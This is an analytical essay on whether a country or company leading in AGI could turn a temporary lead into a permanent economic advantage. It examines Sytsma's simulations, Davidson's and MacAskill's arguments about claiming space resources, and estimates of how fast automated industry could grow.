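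The size of μ is therefore crucial. Sytsma lets it range from 0.003 to 0.1, which corresponds to extra spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3 to 10 per cent of GDP a year. The low end reflects recent cloud spending, about $410 billion a year worldwide. The high end would be on the scale of wartime mobilisation. In the example with 20 per cent decay, μ must exceed 0.033 even with the strongest learning in the simulations (β = 1), so the leader would have to spend more than an extra 3.3 per cent of its GDP a year.

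In mathematical terms, Sytsma's decisive economic advantage exists when some combination of the gaps grows by itself. A head start of any size can fade or become overwhelming, depending on which side of the threshold the economy is on. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the income gap but cannot prevent it. The concept does not imply that the leader can coerce anyone, since the model does not include military force.

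### What the simulations found

Nobody knows most of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. Each run covered 20 years, with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and investment that responded either quickly or slowly. At the top of the ranges, a 24-month head start could put the leader seven times ahead in one dimension before the feedback took over.

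| Head start | Runs that converged | 100-fold income gap, fast investment | 100-fold income gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62% | 58% |

In about a fifth of the runs, the gaps tended to close. In about half (2,024 runs), the leader's income per person reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which corresponds to growing about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the remaining runs, the gaps widened too slowly to reach that level. The leader's income in those runs was on average only about 30 per cent higher after 20 years, so people living in those economies might not notice that a decisive lead was developing.

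Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had self-reinforcing technology. Among the other 82 runs, 80 got there by reinvesting in hardware and two by the development flywheel alone. The runs with self-reinforcing technology typically took about ten years, though some took only three, according to Sytsma's own summary of the report. The others took about 14.5 years.

Sytsma then tested two policies, each at three strengths, that a follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into infrastructure. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to limit the leader's sales in other countries.

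Where technology reinforced itself, the strongest denial prevented a 100-fold gap in about 12 per cent of cases and delayed it by 1.3 years on average in the rest. The strongest containment prevented it in fewer than 1 per cent. Without self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented the gap in 93 per cent of cases and strong containment in 19 per cent. Acting earlier helped, but even strong denial that began early prevented the gap in only about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases.

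Sytsma concludes that the right response depends on which feedback is at work. But the simulations largely assume that late action fails against self-reinforcing technology. The strongest denial policy lowers λx, the strength of that self-reinforcement, by only 0.06, while λx can be as high as 0.5. The policy could therefore stop only a leader whose self-reinforcement was already weak. If a follower could reduce λx by 0.3, for example by obtaining the leader's best models, the results would be very different. The policies also require a follower with a fifth of the leader's income per person to control something that the leader cannot replace. Neither policy involves the follower investing more in its own AI.

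### Why the run shares are not probabilities

These results do not support the conclusion that a leader in AGI has about a 50 per cent chance of becoming 100 times as rich as its rival. Sytsma draws λx uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it is positive in about 62.5 per cent of runs. A positive λx always makes the gaps widen, whatever the other values are, so the choice of range alone makes those runs diverge.

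About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and the published counts show that 1,942 of them (78 per cent) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 that should have had a negative λx, 82 did (about 5 per cent). The next table combines these two rates for different assumed probabilities of self-reinforcing technology, leaving the other ranges unchanged.

| Probability of self-reinforcing technology | Share reaching a 100-fold gap |
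|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (as simulated) | 51% |
| 90% | 70% |

Anyone who doubts that AI will speed up its own improvement enough to outpace copying should think a 100-fold gap is unlikely. The model takes the probability of such a speed-up as an input, so its results can't be used to estimate it.

The upper limit of 0.5 is also open to question. Sytsma starts from AI software that doubles in effectiveness every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Automated research then makes progress four times as fast, which adds three times the original rate. Half of this extra progress counts towards overall technology quality, and the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5.

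However, that number is a speed, meaning that the technology gap grows by 0.5 each year, whereas λx is a coefficient that the model multiplies by the existing gap. They produce the same growth only when the gap equals 1, which is when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. From there, a constant speed advantage of 0.5 a year would make it about 400 times as good after ten years. With λx at 0.5, the ratio would have 65 digits by then. A lower limit would reduce the share of extreme outcomes but would not remove the thresholds.

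The results without self-reinforcing technology also depend on guesses. Sytsma says β and ρ have no empirical precedent and lets each range from 0 to 1. With values that high, about 86 per cent of the draws with a negative λx pass the flywheel threshold. Hardware shortages stop most of these runs from diverging, so the model's conclusions about flywheels depend heavily on how easily a leader can build data centres.

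Two other simplifications in the model affect shares of world output. Its income gap is per person, so a leader with 100 times the follower's income per person but a quarter of its population produces 25 times as much in total, or 96 per cent of combined output. The model also assumes that the blocs do not trade goods or services, so Sytsma leaves out the objection that Davidson considers first. If the follower can buy the leader's AI, as much of the world does now, its use of AI need not fall behind just because its technology does.

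Human labour may also remain useful for longer than the model assumes. In an appendix, Sytsma allows human and AI labour to be imperfect substitutes. Extra AI then adds less to output while humans still do much of the work, and any feedback through deployment is weaker. This would probably affect how fast divergence happens more than whether it can eventually happen, because the effect disappears as AI takes over most of the work.

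### What the model implies about permanence

Sytsma's report is inconsistent about how long a decisive economic advantage would last. In the opening pages, Sytsma describes falling behind as "essentially permanent", but in the conclusion he says the outcome need not be permanent and economies can move from one regime to the other. The conclusion fits the model better, because the model's runs end after 20 years and nothing in its equations represents the limits of technology.

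Without such limits, the gaps soon become impossibly large. They are measured as logarithms, so doubling a gap squares the ratio between leader and follower. At λx = 0.5, a technology gap doubles about every 17 months. If the leader's technology starts out twice as good, the ratio rises to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 with successive doublings, and passes four billion after about seven years. If technology had only 17 doublings left before maturity, the leader could never be more than about 130,000 times ahead, even if the follower made no progress, yet the ratio in the model would exceed that limit in under six years.

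Sytsma acknowledges part of this in a footnote. The equations are linear, so a follower 100 times behind closes the same proportion of the gap each year as one only slightly behind. In reality, a follower that is further behind has more to copy. Sytsma writes that if catch-up became stronger as the gap widened, unlimited divergence would turn into "convergence toward a very large, but finite, gap".

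The footnote rules out a lead that grows forever, but a finite lead could still be permanent. If λx starts at 0.2 and falls by 0.04 for every unit of Δx, then, ignoring deployment, the gap grows until Δx is 5, where the leader's technology is about 150 times as good. The gap then stays constant because the leader discovers things just fast enough to replace what the follower copies.

A ceiling on technology has a more drastic effect. At technological maturity, the leader can no longer use better AI to improve AI, and it can learn nothing more from deployment. In the model, β falls to zero, and λx becomes negative because it reflects only the follower's catching up. With β at zero, the left-hand side of both thresholds is zero, so neither loop can sustain the gap. The technology gap starts to shrink, even if it had been growing explosively.

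The technology gap could take decades to close. If the logarithm of a 100-fold gap shrinks by 15 per cent a year, the gap falls to twofold after about 13 years, and the leader is only 10 per cent ahead after about 26. At 5 per cent a year, these periods become about 38 and 78 years. The follower has to keep catching up, and a leader with far greater resources might well prevent that. But the economic feedback that created the lead would no longer protect it.

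*Agreements Have a Clock* shows how an end point changes such a race. In its model, the follower starts six months behind, and each country's technology advances towards a final milestone. In one version, the race ends when the first country reaches that milestone. In another, the follower continues until it gets there too. A model of the second kind can be used to calculate when the follower arrives, but Sytsma's equations cannot, because they have no end point.

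One feedback loop in Sytsma's model could survive technological maturity. Once technology is equal, the hardware gap shrinks only if μ is smaller than |λh|, the rate at which the gap decays. In the simulations, μ is almost always smaller, since it is at most 0.1 and |λh| is at least 0.1. A leader that reinvested more heavily could keep widening its lead in data centres and power stations, but only while it had space for them and enough energy to run them.

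## The case that a leader can make its share permanent

If a leader took most of the unclaimed energy and matter beyond Earth before the laggards caught up, it could keep its advantage even after losing its technological lead. The laggards would eventually have the same technology, but far fewer resources to use it on.

### Davidson's argument from new resources

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson calls this the Grabbing New Resources Argument. He mentions the high seas and patents, but the argument rests mainly on sunlight. By simple geometry, Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two-billionths, which is about four times too much.) Davidson reckons that harnessing all of the Sun's energy could raise economic output about a billionfold if raw materials did not run short. A country that used a temporary lead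 to take the whole solar system would control more than 99.9 per cent of all resources. He thinks it could then plausibly secure everything beyond the solar system.

Once countries expand into space, their holdings on Earth soon stop mattering. Suppose a leader has 30 per cent of Earth's resources and takes 87 per cent of all new ones. When the new resources are N times as large as Earth's, the leader's share of the total is

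(0.30 + 0.87N) / (1 + N)

This comes to 82 per cent when N is 10 and 86 per cent when N is 100. A hundred times the sunlight that reaches Earth is only about one part in 22 million of the Sun's output, so the argument does not require a leader to surround the Sun with solar collectors.

The high seas, the waters beyond any country's economic zone, offer a smaller version of the same opportunity. They cover a little under half of the planet. A leader that took 87 per cent of the sunlight falling on them, and kept 30 per cent of the rest, would have about 56 per cent of Earth's sunlight. Patents would not help for long, because they usually expire after 20 years.

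### Keeping a share and enlarging it

The more modest of Davidson's two claims is that a leader can make a temporary share of world output permanent even if it takes new resources only in proportion to its output. In his example, the United States has 90 per cent of world output. Its lead fades if it takes no new resources, but if it takes 90 per cent of the solar system's resources while it is still ahead, it keeps its 90 per cent share after everyone has the same technology.

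A leader can make its share permanent without a winner-takes-all contest, by expanding while its share of output is unusually high. Rockets, robots and solar collectors are industrial products, so a country with 90 per cent of the world's output can make 90 per cent of them. The other countries make the remaining 10 per cent and claim resources with them. The leader doesn't have to shut anyone out or reach anything first.

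Davidson's bolder claim is that a leader might take more than its proportion, and so enlarge its share. He asks whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could end up with more than 90 per cent of the solar system. He thinks this is plausible, but does not try to settle it. A formula that economists use for contests gives an idea of how much being ahead would have to pay:

share of new resources = sᵐ / (sᵐ + (1 − s)ᵐ)

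Here s is the leader's share of output, and everyone else competes as a single bloc. If m is 1, each side claims in proportion to its output. The higher m is, the more the larger side gains from being larger.

| Leader's share of output | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 12% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

For a leader with 60 per cent of output to win 90 per cent of new resources, m would have to be about 5.4. A leader with less than half of world output would lose from such a contest if the others stayed united. Whether m is above 1 in space depends on engineering and law. A crude way to raise m would be to fill Earth's orbits with debris after leaving, but Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* concludes that this probably would not stop others from launching.

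Davidson has also questioned how much space adds. Commenting on Jordan Stone's *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an EA Forum post about contests for Earth, the solar system and the galaxy, he guesses that a country could become dominant without going to space, because Earth leaves enough room for growth. Even if he is right, others could eventually match the technology behind that dominance, so space could still determine whether it lasted.

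### The timing of claims

Proportional claiming preserves the share that the leader has while countries are claiming resources, which may be much lower than its highest share. Davidson gives no formula for this, but one follows from his assumption. Let S(t) be the leader's share of world output at time t, and let c(t) be the amount of resources that all countries together claim per year. If we ignore Earth's own resources, which are tiny by comparison, then

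lasting share = ∫ S(t) c(t) dt / ∫ c(t) dt

This is the average of the leader's share over the claiming period, weighted by how much countries claim at each moment.

Take the earlier example of a leader with 30 per cent of Earth's resources and a one-year lead, in a world where productivity doubles every three months. Its share of output is 87 per cent when growth stops. About eight months later, the laggards have caught up enough to bring it down to 50 per cent. Suppose that countries buy rights to the Sun's output at two equal auctions, one at each of these times, and that each country buys in proportion to its output. The rights lie idle in the meantime. The leader's lasting share is then

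0.5 × 87% + 0.5 × 50% ≈ 69%

Other schedules give very different results for the same leader.

| When countries claim the resources | Leader's lasting share |
|---|---|
| All at the leader's peak | 87% |
| Half at the peak, half eight months later | 69% |
| A tenth at the peak, the rest after the laggards catch up | 36% |
| All after the laggards catch up | 30% |

A lead that peaks before anyone can claim resources therefore does very little to make the leader's share permanent. Even a leader that produces 99 per cent of world output for decades keeps little of its advantage if the others catch up before then.

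In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that if whoever reaches a star system first keeps it, the groups with the most power at the time of early settlement could hold on to that power indefinitely. If governments auction the star systems instead, he argues, the advantage goes to whoever is richest at the time. An auction might disadvantage laggards less than he suggests, though, because they could borrow. A country one year behind will produce almost as much over its whole future, per unit of resource, as the leader will. If lenders trusted it to repay, it could bid nearly as much as if it had already caught up.

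Timing works differently when claimed resources start producing immediately. Solar collectors can power the factories that make more collectors, so resources the leader claims early raise its output and help it claim more. As long as it is also ahead in technology, it gets more from each new resource than the laggards do. Its share of output then rises above 87 per cent, and proportional claiming gives it a growing share of the remaining resources. Proportional claiming, which Davidson treats as a way to preserve a share, also enlarges it in this case.

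The next table assumes that the leader starts with 30 per cent of Earth's resources and is 16 times as productive as the laggards until its technological lead suddenly ends. It also assumes that everyone always claims resources in proportion to their current output.

| New resources in use when the lead ends, relative to Earth's | Leader's lasting share |
|---|---|
| 1% | 31% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 100% | 62% |
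| 10 times | 92% |
| 100 times | 99% |

After the lead ends, each country's share of output equals its share of resources, so claiming more resources in proportion to those shares leaves them unchanged. The leader only has to stay ahead until industry in space has outgrown industry on Earth, even if some sunlight is still unclaimed by then.

This matters because countries would probably claim most of the resources very late. Stone describes a 2013 plan for building a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, in which mining takes 31 years and 99 per cent of the material comes out in the last four. If a leader took 87 per cent of the material mined in the first 27 years but only half of what was mined after that, it would end up with just over 50 per cent of the total. But the others would find it hard to take half in the last four years, because they would start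 that period with about a seventh as much mining equipment as the leader.

### MacAskill and Moorhouse on offworld resources

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published five months before Davidson's essay, warned that a country or company that took offworld resources first could "utterly dominate others without ever engaging in military actions". The others could keep everything they own on Earth and grow richer while their share of world output shrank to almost nothing.

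The historical precedent cited for this is Russia, which increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better military technology than its neighbours. It remains powerful today largely because of that land, despite the political upheavals since. This is decent evidence that a country can keep territory after losing the advantage that won it, but poor evidence that a leader could expand peacefully, because Russia conquered the people who already lived in Siberia. Russia also has about a ninth of the world's land but produces only a few per cent of its output. A large share of resources brings a large share of output only if countries use their resources about equally well, which they clearly do not today but might at technological maturity.

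The paper also considers how a leader could secure a lasting advantage on Earth. The leader might buy up rare minerals and good sites for power stations before others recognised their value, build huge solar farms on the high seas, or use its temporary influence to shape international rules in its favour. But the sunlight reaching Earth limits what any of this could yield, whereas a claim in space could be many millions of times larger.

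In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill warns that a temporary technological advantage could become "permanent material superiority". In a post, *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, he writes that the solar system's resources could give one country or company more power than the rest of the world combined. If actors claimed these resources in proportion to their economic output, a leader could gain that much power by producing more than half of world output while the resources were being claimed.

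He suggests delaying large-scale claims through treaties or restraint by the leading countries. He wants to keep humanity's options open while it decides how to divide space, but a delay would also affect who ends up with what. In the auction example, a ban lasting until one year after growth stopped would cut the leader's lasting share from 87 to 30 per cent. With a five-year lag, the ban would have to last five years.

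One version of the proposal would take effect only once the space economy had reached 1 per cent of Earth's. By then proportional claims would hardly have changed anyone's share, so the threshold is low enough in principle. But if industry in space doubled every month, it would grow from 1 per cent of Earth's economy to match it in less than seven months. Governments would need to agree on the rules and how to enforce them well before the space economy neared the threshold.

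### Rivals who foresee the outcome

The main objection is that rivals would anticipate this. In the auction example, the laggards get 13 per cent of the new resources if they are claimed at the leader's peak and 70 per cent if they are claimed after the laggards catch up. A government that understood this would have strong reason to bargain, resist or start claiming resources early. Davidson raises this objection himself, writing that if other countries expected America to become strong enough to dominate them completely, they might limit a country with 60 per cent of world output to 60 per cent of the new resources.

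Laggards would find it hard to start expanding before the leader, because they get the necessary technology later. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that nobody with the technology would wait even a year, since that would be like the United States choosing not to grow for a century. Laggards can instead spend a larger share of their output on expansion. But if a leader with 87 per cent of world output spends 5 per cent of it on claiming resources, the others have to spend a third of theirs to claim as much. Governments have spent more than that on major wars, though rarely for long.

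The laggards could also use force. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect other states to be more likely to intervene, while they still can, if exclusive claims clearly violate international law. Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, introduces a podcast in which Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discuss jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites as possible responses to an American attempt to lock rivals out of space. Davidson's conclusion that the United States could "likely make this lead permanent" applies only if nobody tries to stop it by force.

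Davidson's brief reply to the objection is that the leader might be able to make a credible promise not to infringe on other countries' sovereignty. Countries that believed it would have less reason to fear being outgrown. He does not explain how the leader could make this promise credible, but *Persistent Path-Dependence* offers one possibility. Two countries could build their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty, and let each other verify that they had done so. This would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally than anyone has today. The leader would also have to bind itself before it expanded, because afterwards nobody would be strong enough to punish it for breaking its word.

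Even a credible promise of this kind protects only what the others already have. The leader could respect every border on Earth and still take nearly all of the Sun's output. It would have to offer a share of that output to countries that wanted more than safety.

MacAskill argues for sharing in an essay for Forethought, although the essay is about the race to superintelligence. He says that 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. The average share is the same in both cases, so his argument holds for a government that values the first half of the pie more than the second. A government that cared only about its average share would be indifferent.

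How much the leader would have to offer depends on what the laggards could get without a deal. If they thought they had a 20 per cent chance of delaying all claims until they had caught up, they would expect 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 13, or about 24 per cent of the new resources, and would have reason to reject anything less. If their chance were 50 per cent, they could hold out for about 42 per cent. Losses from a conflict would lower these figures, as would waiting if the leader kept getting stronger. MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan will have substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, because they make chips and chipmaking equipment that the leader cannot quickly replace. They would have to use that power before the leader learned to make these products itself.

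## How large a lead can grow before the limits are reached

How much a leader can claim and how hard it can bargain depend on how far ahead it gets before growth ends. If output doubles every d months, a leader τ months ahead is 2^(τ/d) times as productive as the laggards. If N doublings remain before the limits, the leader reaches them after N × d months and the laggards τ months later. Faster growth therefore makes the leader's productivity advantage larger but also ends it sooner.

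### How many doublings remain

Energy is the easiest resource to measure. Humanity's energy use would have to double about 13 times to equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and about 31 more times to equal the Sun's total output. The table shows how long these doublings would take and how far ahead the leader would be with a six-month lead.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag | Time to use all sunlight on Earth | Time to use the Sun's whole output |
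|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 times | 390 years | 1,300 years |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 13 years | 44 years |
| 3 months | 4 times | 3.3 years | 11 years |
| 1 month | 64 times | 1.1 years | 3.7 years |

If productivity doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as productive as the laggards for more than four decades. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as productive, but for less than four years.

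The number of doublings left also limits the size of the lead. If output doubled every week, the leader would finish the 13 doublings available on Earth in three months, before a laggard six months behind had started. Its output would then be about 8,000 (2¹³) times the laggard's, and it could not extend its lead without expanding beyond Earth.

These counts are rough because energy is only one measure of output. Getting more output from each unit of energy would add doublings, and shortages of particular materials could remove some.

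### Waste heat

Growth on Earth might have to stop well before 13 doublings. Almost all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. The rate at which Earth radiates heat is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. If industry adds heat equal to a fraction x of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, the temperature at which Earth radiates, now about 255 kelvin, has to rise by a factor of (1 + x)^(1/4).

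Humanity's present energy use equals about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Earth absorbs about 70 per cent of that sunlight, so present use is about 0.014 per cent of what Earth absorbs. The next table covers the case in which all additional energy comes from sources other than sunlight falling on Earth, such as nuclear fusion or power beamed from space. It leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would increase the warming.

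| Doublings of energy use | Added heat, relative to absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9% | 0.6°C |
| 8 | 3.7% | 2.3°C |
| 10 | 15% | 9°C |
| 13 | 117% | 55°C |

The practical limit for these sources is therefore around eight doublings. Solar panels on the ground do better because most of the light they collect would have warmed the surface anyway. But panels are darker than desert sand, so they absorb some light that the sand would have reflected.

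Heat is also a shared problem. If the leader used enough energy to warm the planet by two degrees, the laggards would have little room to do the same, even if they still had all their land. Industry in space avoids this, which gives a fast-growing country another reason to go there early.

### How fast factories could copy themselves

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving, is the most detailed calculation so far of how fast an automated industry could double. His answer is close to the estimate of about a year in Davidson's Forethought essay. Binder starts from American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then calculates how fast the whole system could grow if robots and AI did all the work and industry reinvested everything it made.

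The calculation is easiest to follow for an economy with a single industry. Let a be the part of each unit of output that production uses up, k the capital needed to produce one unit a year, and δ the fraction of capital that wears out each year. The fastest possible growth rate is then

g = (1 − a)/k − δ

Suppose production uses up 40 per cent of output, each unit of annual output requires one unit of capital, and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. If all the remaining output is invested, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 55 per cent a year and doubles in about 15 months. When the model is divided into 398 industries, the slowest-growing essential inputs limit the growth of the rest, and growth is fastest in an economy with far more machinery, metal and construction than today's.

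Binder then makes the assumptions more realistic one at a time. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in years.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Equipment used as much as today | Staffed around the clock | Running every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and chips cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy cost more | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
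| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Robots make little difference to the size of a lead because they would be cheap relative to the work they do. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour and works day and night pays for itself in six weeks. How much each country consumes matters much more. In Binder's example, two countries start out equal, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second, so a country that is several months behind could make up the gap if it were willing to consume less.

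Energy could also slow growth. Building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. An all-electric economy would double more slowly, in about 1.5 years with solar power and batteries or 1.4 years with nuclear power, compared with 0.9 years on fossil fuels.

All these figures describe an economy already reorganised for growth. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools for that. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the reorganisation, treating energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. He finds that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation. If the economy reinvests half its output and construction takes half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second 2.3. If every later doubling took a year, the 13 doublings on Earth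 would take about 18 years.

A six-month lag would therefore give the leader only a small advantage at first. Its output would be about 8 per cent higher than the laggards' during the first doubling and about 16 per cent higher during the second. It would reach 1.4 times theirs only when output was doubling every year. By then, the laggards would have had more than six years to react.

Better production methods could speed this up. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks what would change if industry chose its methods for a world with cheap labour and very high returns on capital. Factories would no longer need offices, for example, and machines would not have to last 30 years. Some old methods would become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill employed more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel, which is an advantage when robots are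 cheap. He estimates doubling times of four to eight months and thinks existing or historical methods could not make them much shorter.

A commenter on that part, who describes himself as an engineer, gets a doubling time of about five weeks by assuming machines five times smaller, since many industrial processes run faster at smaller scale. He calls his analysis much cruder than Binder's. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling in a podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?* They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs machines that copy themselves, and finally builds things atom by atom, a phase for which nobody has an input-output table.

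Industry today grows much more slowly than any of these speeds. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that robot production doubles about every three years on average. Output cannot rise much above its current trend until new factories open, and a shortage of high-precision gears limits humanoid robot production to around 500,000 a year, about 30 times the current level.

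A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspects that chips would be the bottleneck, because chipmaking is complex and new plants take a long time to build. Binder replies that an automated economy could start expanding chip production early, since chips are a small part of the capital it needs. His reply addresses the cost of expansion better than the time it takes, and he admits he has not studied the bottleneck in detail.

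### A company that outgrows the world

In Davidson's example, a company has nine months to outgrow the rest of the world, which has $400 trillion of physical capital. The company starts with $1 trillion, which he calls a generous assumption. Eight doublings would bring it to only $256 trillion, so it would need nine, an average of one a month, which would bring it to $512 trillion.

At slower speeds, the company does not come close.

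| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |
| 8 months | $2.2 trillion | 5.8 years |
| 4 months | $4.8 trillion | 2.9 years |
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |

This assumes that everyone else's capital stays the same. If the company's capital doubled every year and everyone else's doubled every two years, the company would need about 17 years to overtake the rest of the world.

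Construction time makes monthly doubling even harder. If machines become useful only after a delay of L months, doubling every d months requires each machine to produce 2^(L/d) times as much as it would need to without the delay. A factory that takes six months to build ties up its capital for about three months on average, because builders add materials gradually. With a three-month delay, monthly doubling requires 8 times the output, so the company's machines would have to produce their own value in new machines every five or six days instead of every six weeks.

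Tesla took 168 days to build its Shanghai factory, which Binder treats as close to the best current practice. The leading AI company would therefore need new construction methods as well as faster machines. It would also need the government not to intervene, although Davidson notes that a company with so much industrial capacity could turn that capacity into military power.

### Whether growth will accelerate enough

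Economists who study this question usually call growth explosive when world output rises by at least 30 per cent a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30 per cent growth, a six-month lead would put the leader only 14 per cent ahead in output, compared with 1.5 per cent at 3 per cent growth. A lead of a few months would become overwhelming only if growth were far faster than what many economists already consider implausible.

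Benjamin Jones reviewed a 2021 report by Davidson on explosive growth, and in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* he calls 30 per cent growth "very unlikely". Davidson had pointed out that growth rose tenfold in the past, from about 0.3 to 3 per cent a year, so another tenfold rise, to 30 per cent, had some precedent. Jones answers that the ratio depends on a guess about the distant past. If growth was once 0.03 per cent, it has risen a hundredfold, which would make 300 per cent growth seem just as plausible. History does show that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

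He also doubts that society could absorb such growth. At 30 per cent a year, people would be about 700 times as rich after 25 years (Jones rounds this to 1,000). Most existing equipment would become obsolete within a few years, and the people who own it or work with it would lobby to prevent that.

But Jones's main argument concerns bottlenecks. When one industry becomes extremely productive, its prices fall and other industries make up more of the economy. In 2018, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, but farming has shrunk from about half of American GDP to a couple of per cent. Self-driving cars would replace drivers without making journeys faster. In research, an AI system that needed a larger particle accelerator to test its theories would have to wait for someone to build it.

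Davidson replies that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3 per cent growth. He adds that raising everyone's consumption from about $10,000 a year to the $1 million that some rich people already consume would be a 100-fold increase. Over 18 years, that would mean growth of about 30 per cent a year without any new kinds of consumer goods. This is a fair answer to the claim that such growth is unimaginable, but it does not show that AI could remove the bottlenecks.

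In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weigh nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and people's preference for human-made goods. They think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are about even. They write that many of the objections are based on a limit but don't include an estimate of how much growth it would allow. They take regulation more seriously, but think that stopping AI-driven growth would generally require lasting global cooperation.

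One of their models has no technological progress at all. Growth still exceeds 30 per cent a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of enough computing capacity to replace one worker and s is the share of output that the economy saves. They estimate c at about $15,000, in which case saving 20 per cent is enough. This estimate relies on a very uncertain guess about how much computation the human brain does. If the true cost were ten times as high, the economy would have to save everything it produced.

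Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the bottleneck argument numbers. In their model, production consists of many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks done worst hold back all the others. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

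(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The parameter σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With σ set at 0.3 and cognitive work accounting for about a third of GDP, automating all of that work perfectly would raise output by less than a fifth.

In simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. Even at that rate, a six-month lag would amount to a gap of little more than 1 per cent. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The results are preliminary, and the historical data rely on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks industry automated and when.

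Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the last one. The formula above gives only a 3.6-fold increase for the same case because it keeps the number of workers on the last task fixed. If 20 times as many people did that task equally well, the formula would give a 72-fold increase. The possible growth therefore depends heavily on whether displaced workers can do the tasks that machines cannot.

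They also measure different things. The two Joneses and Tonetti study GDP, which misses much of the increase in the quantity of goods like corn or computing because their prices fall. Binder counts steel, electricity and machines. For a contest between countries, Binder's measure is better, because a drone is no less dangerous when its price falls. A machine economy could also grow without automating babysitting or restaurant service. But it would need to automate mining, construction and repair completely or almost completely, and a bottleneck in any of them would slow its growth.

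Binder's calculation assumes that this automation has already happened. Vasco Grilo, who cross-posted Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) to the EA Forum, comments that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder writes that forecasts of slow growth amount to forecasts that full automation will not happen, and that these may be right. The case against explosive growth is strongest for the next few decades and weaker for a time when machines could do every job in a factory or a mine.

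### Whether software levels off before industry

Growth could accelerate in both AI software and physical industry, but perhaps not at the same time. 80,000 Hours explains in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that software progress accelerates on its own if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. Past research suggests that it may well do so.

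If software levels off first, a laggard six months behind has equally good AI six months after the leader reaches that plateau. At Binder's initial pace, the leader's industry would have grown by only 8 per cent in that time. Nearly all the industrial doublings possible on Earth would still lie ahead, and from then on the laggard could grow just as fast.

The leader does better if its industry grows fast enough to give it a majority of the world's useful industrial capital before the others get equal AI. If it starts with a share s and the others' industry doesn't grow, it needs log₂((1 − s)/s) doublings to reach half. The table shows how fast that growth would have to be with a six-month lead in AI.

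| Leader's starting share of industry | Doublings needed | Longest doubling time that works |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6 | 10 months |
| 25% | 1.6 | 3.8 months |
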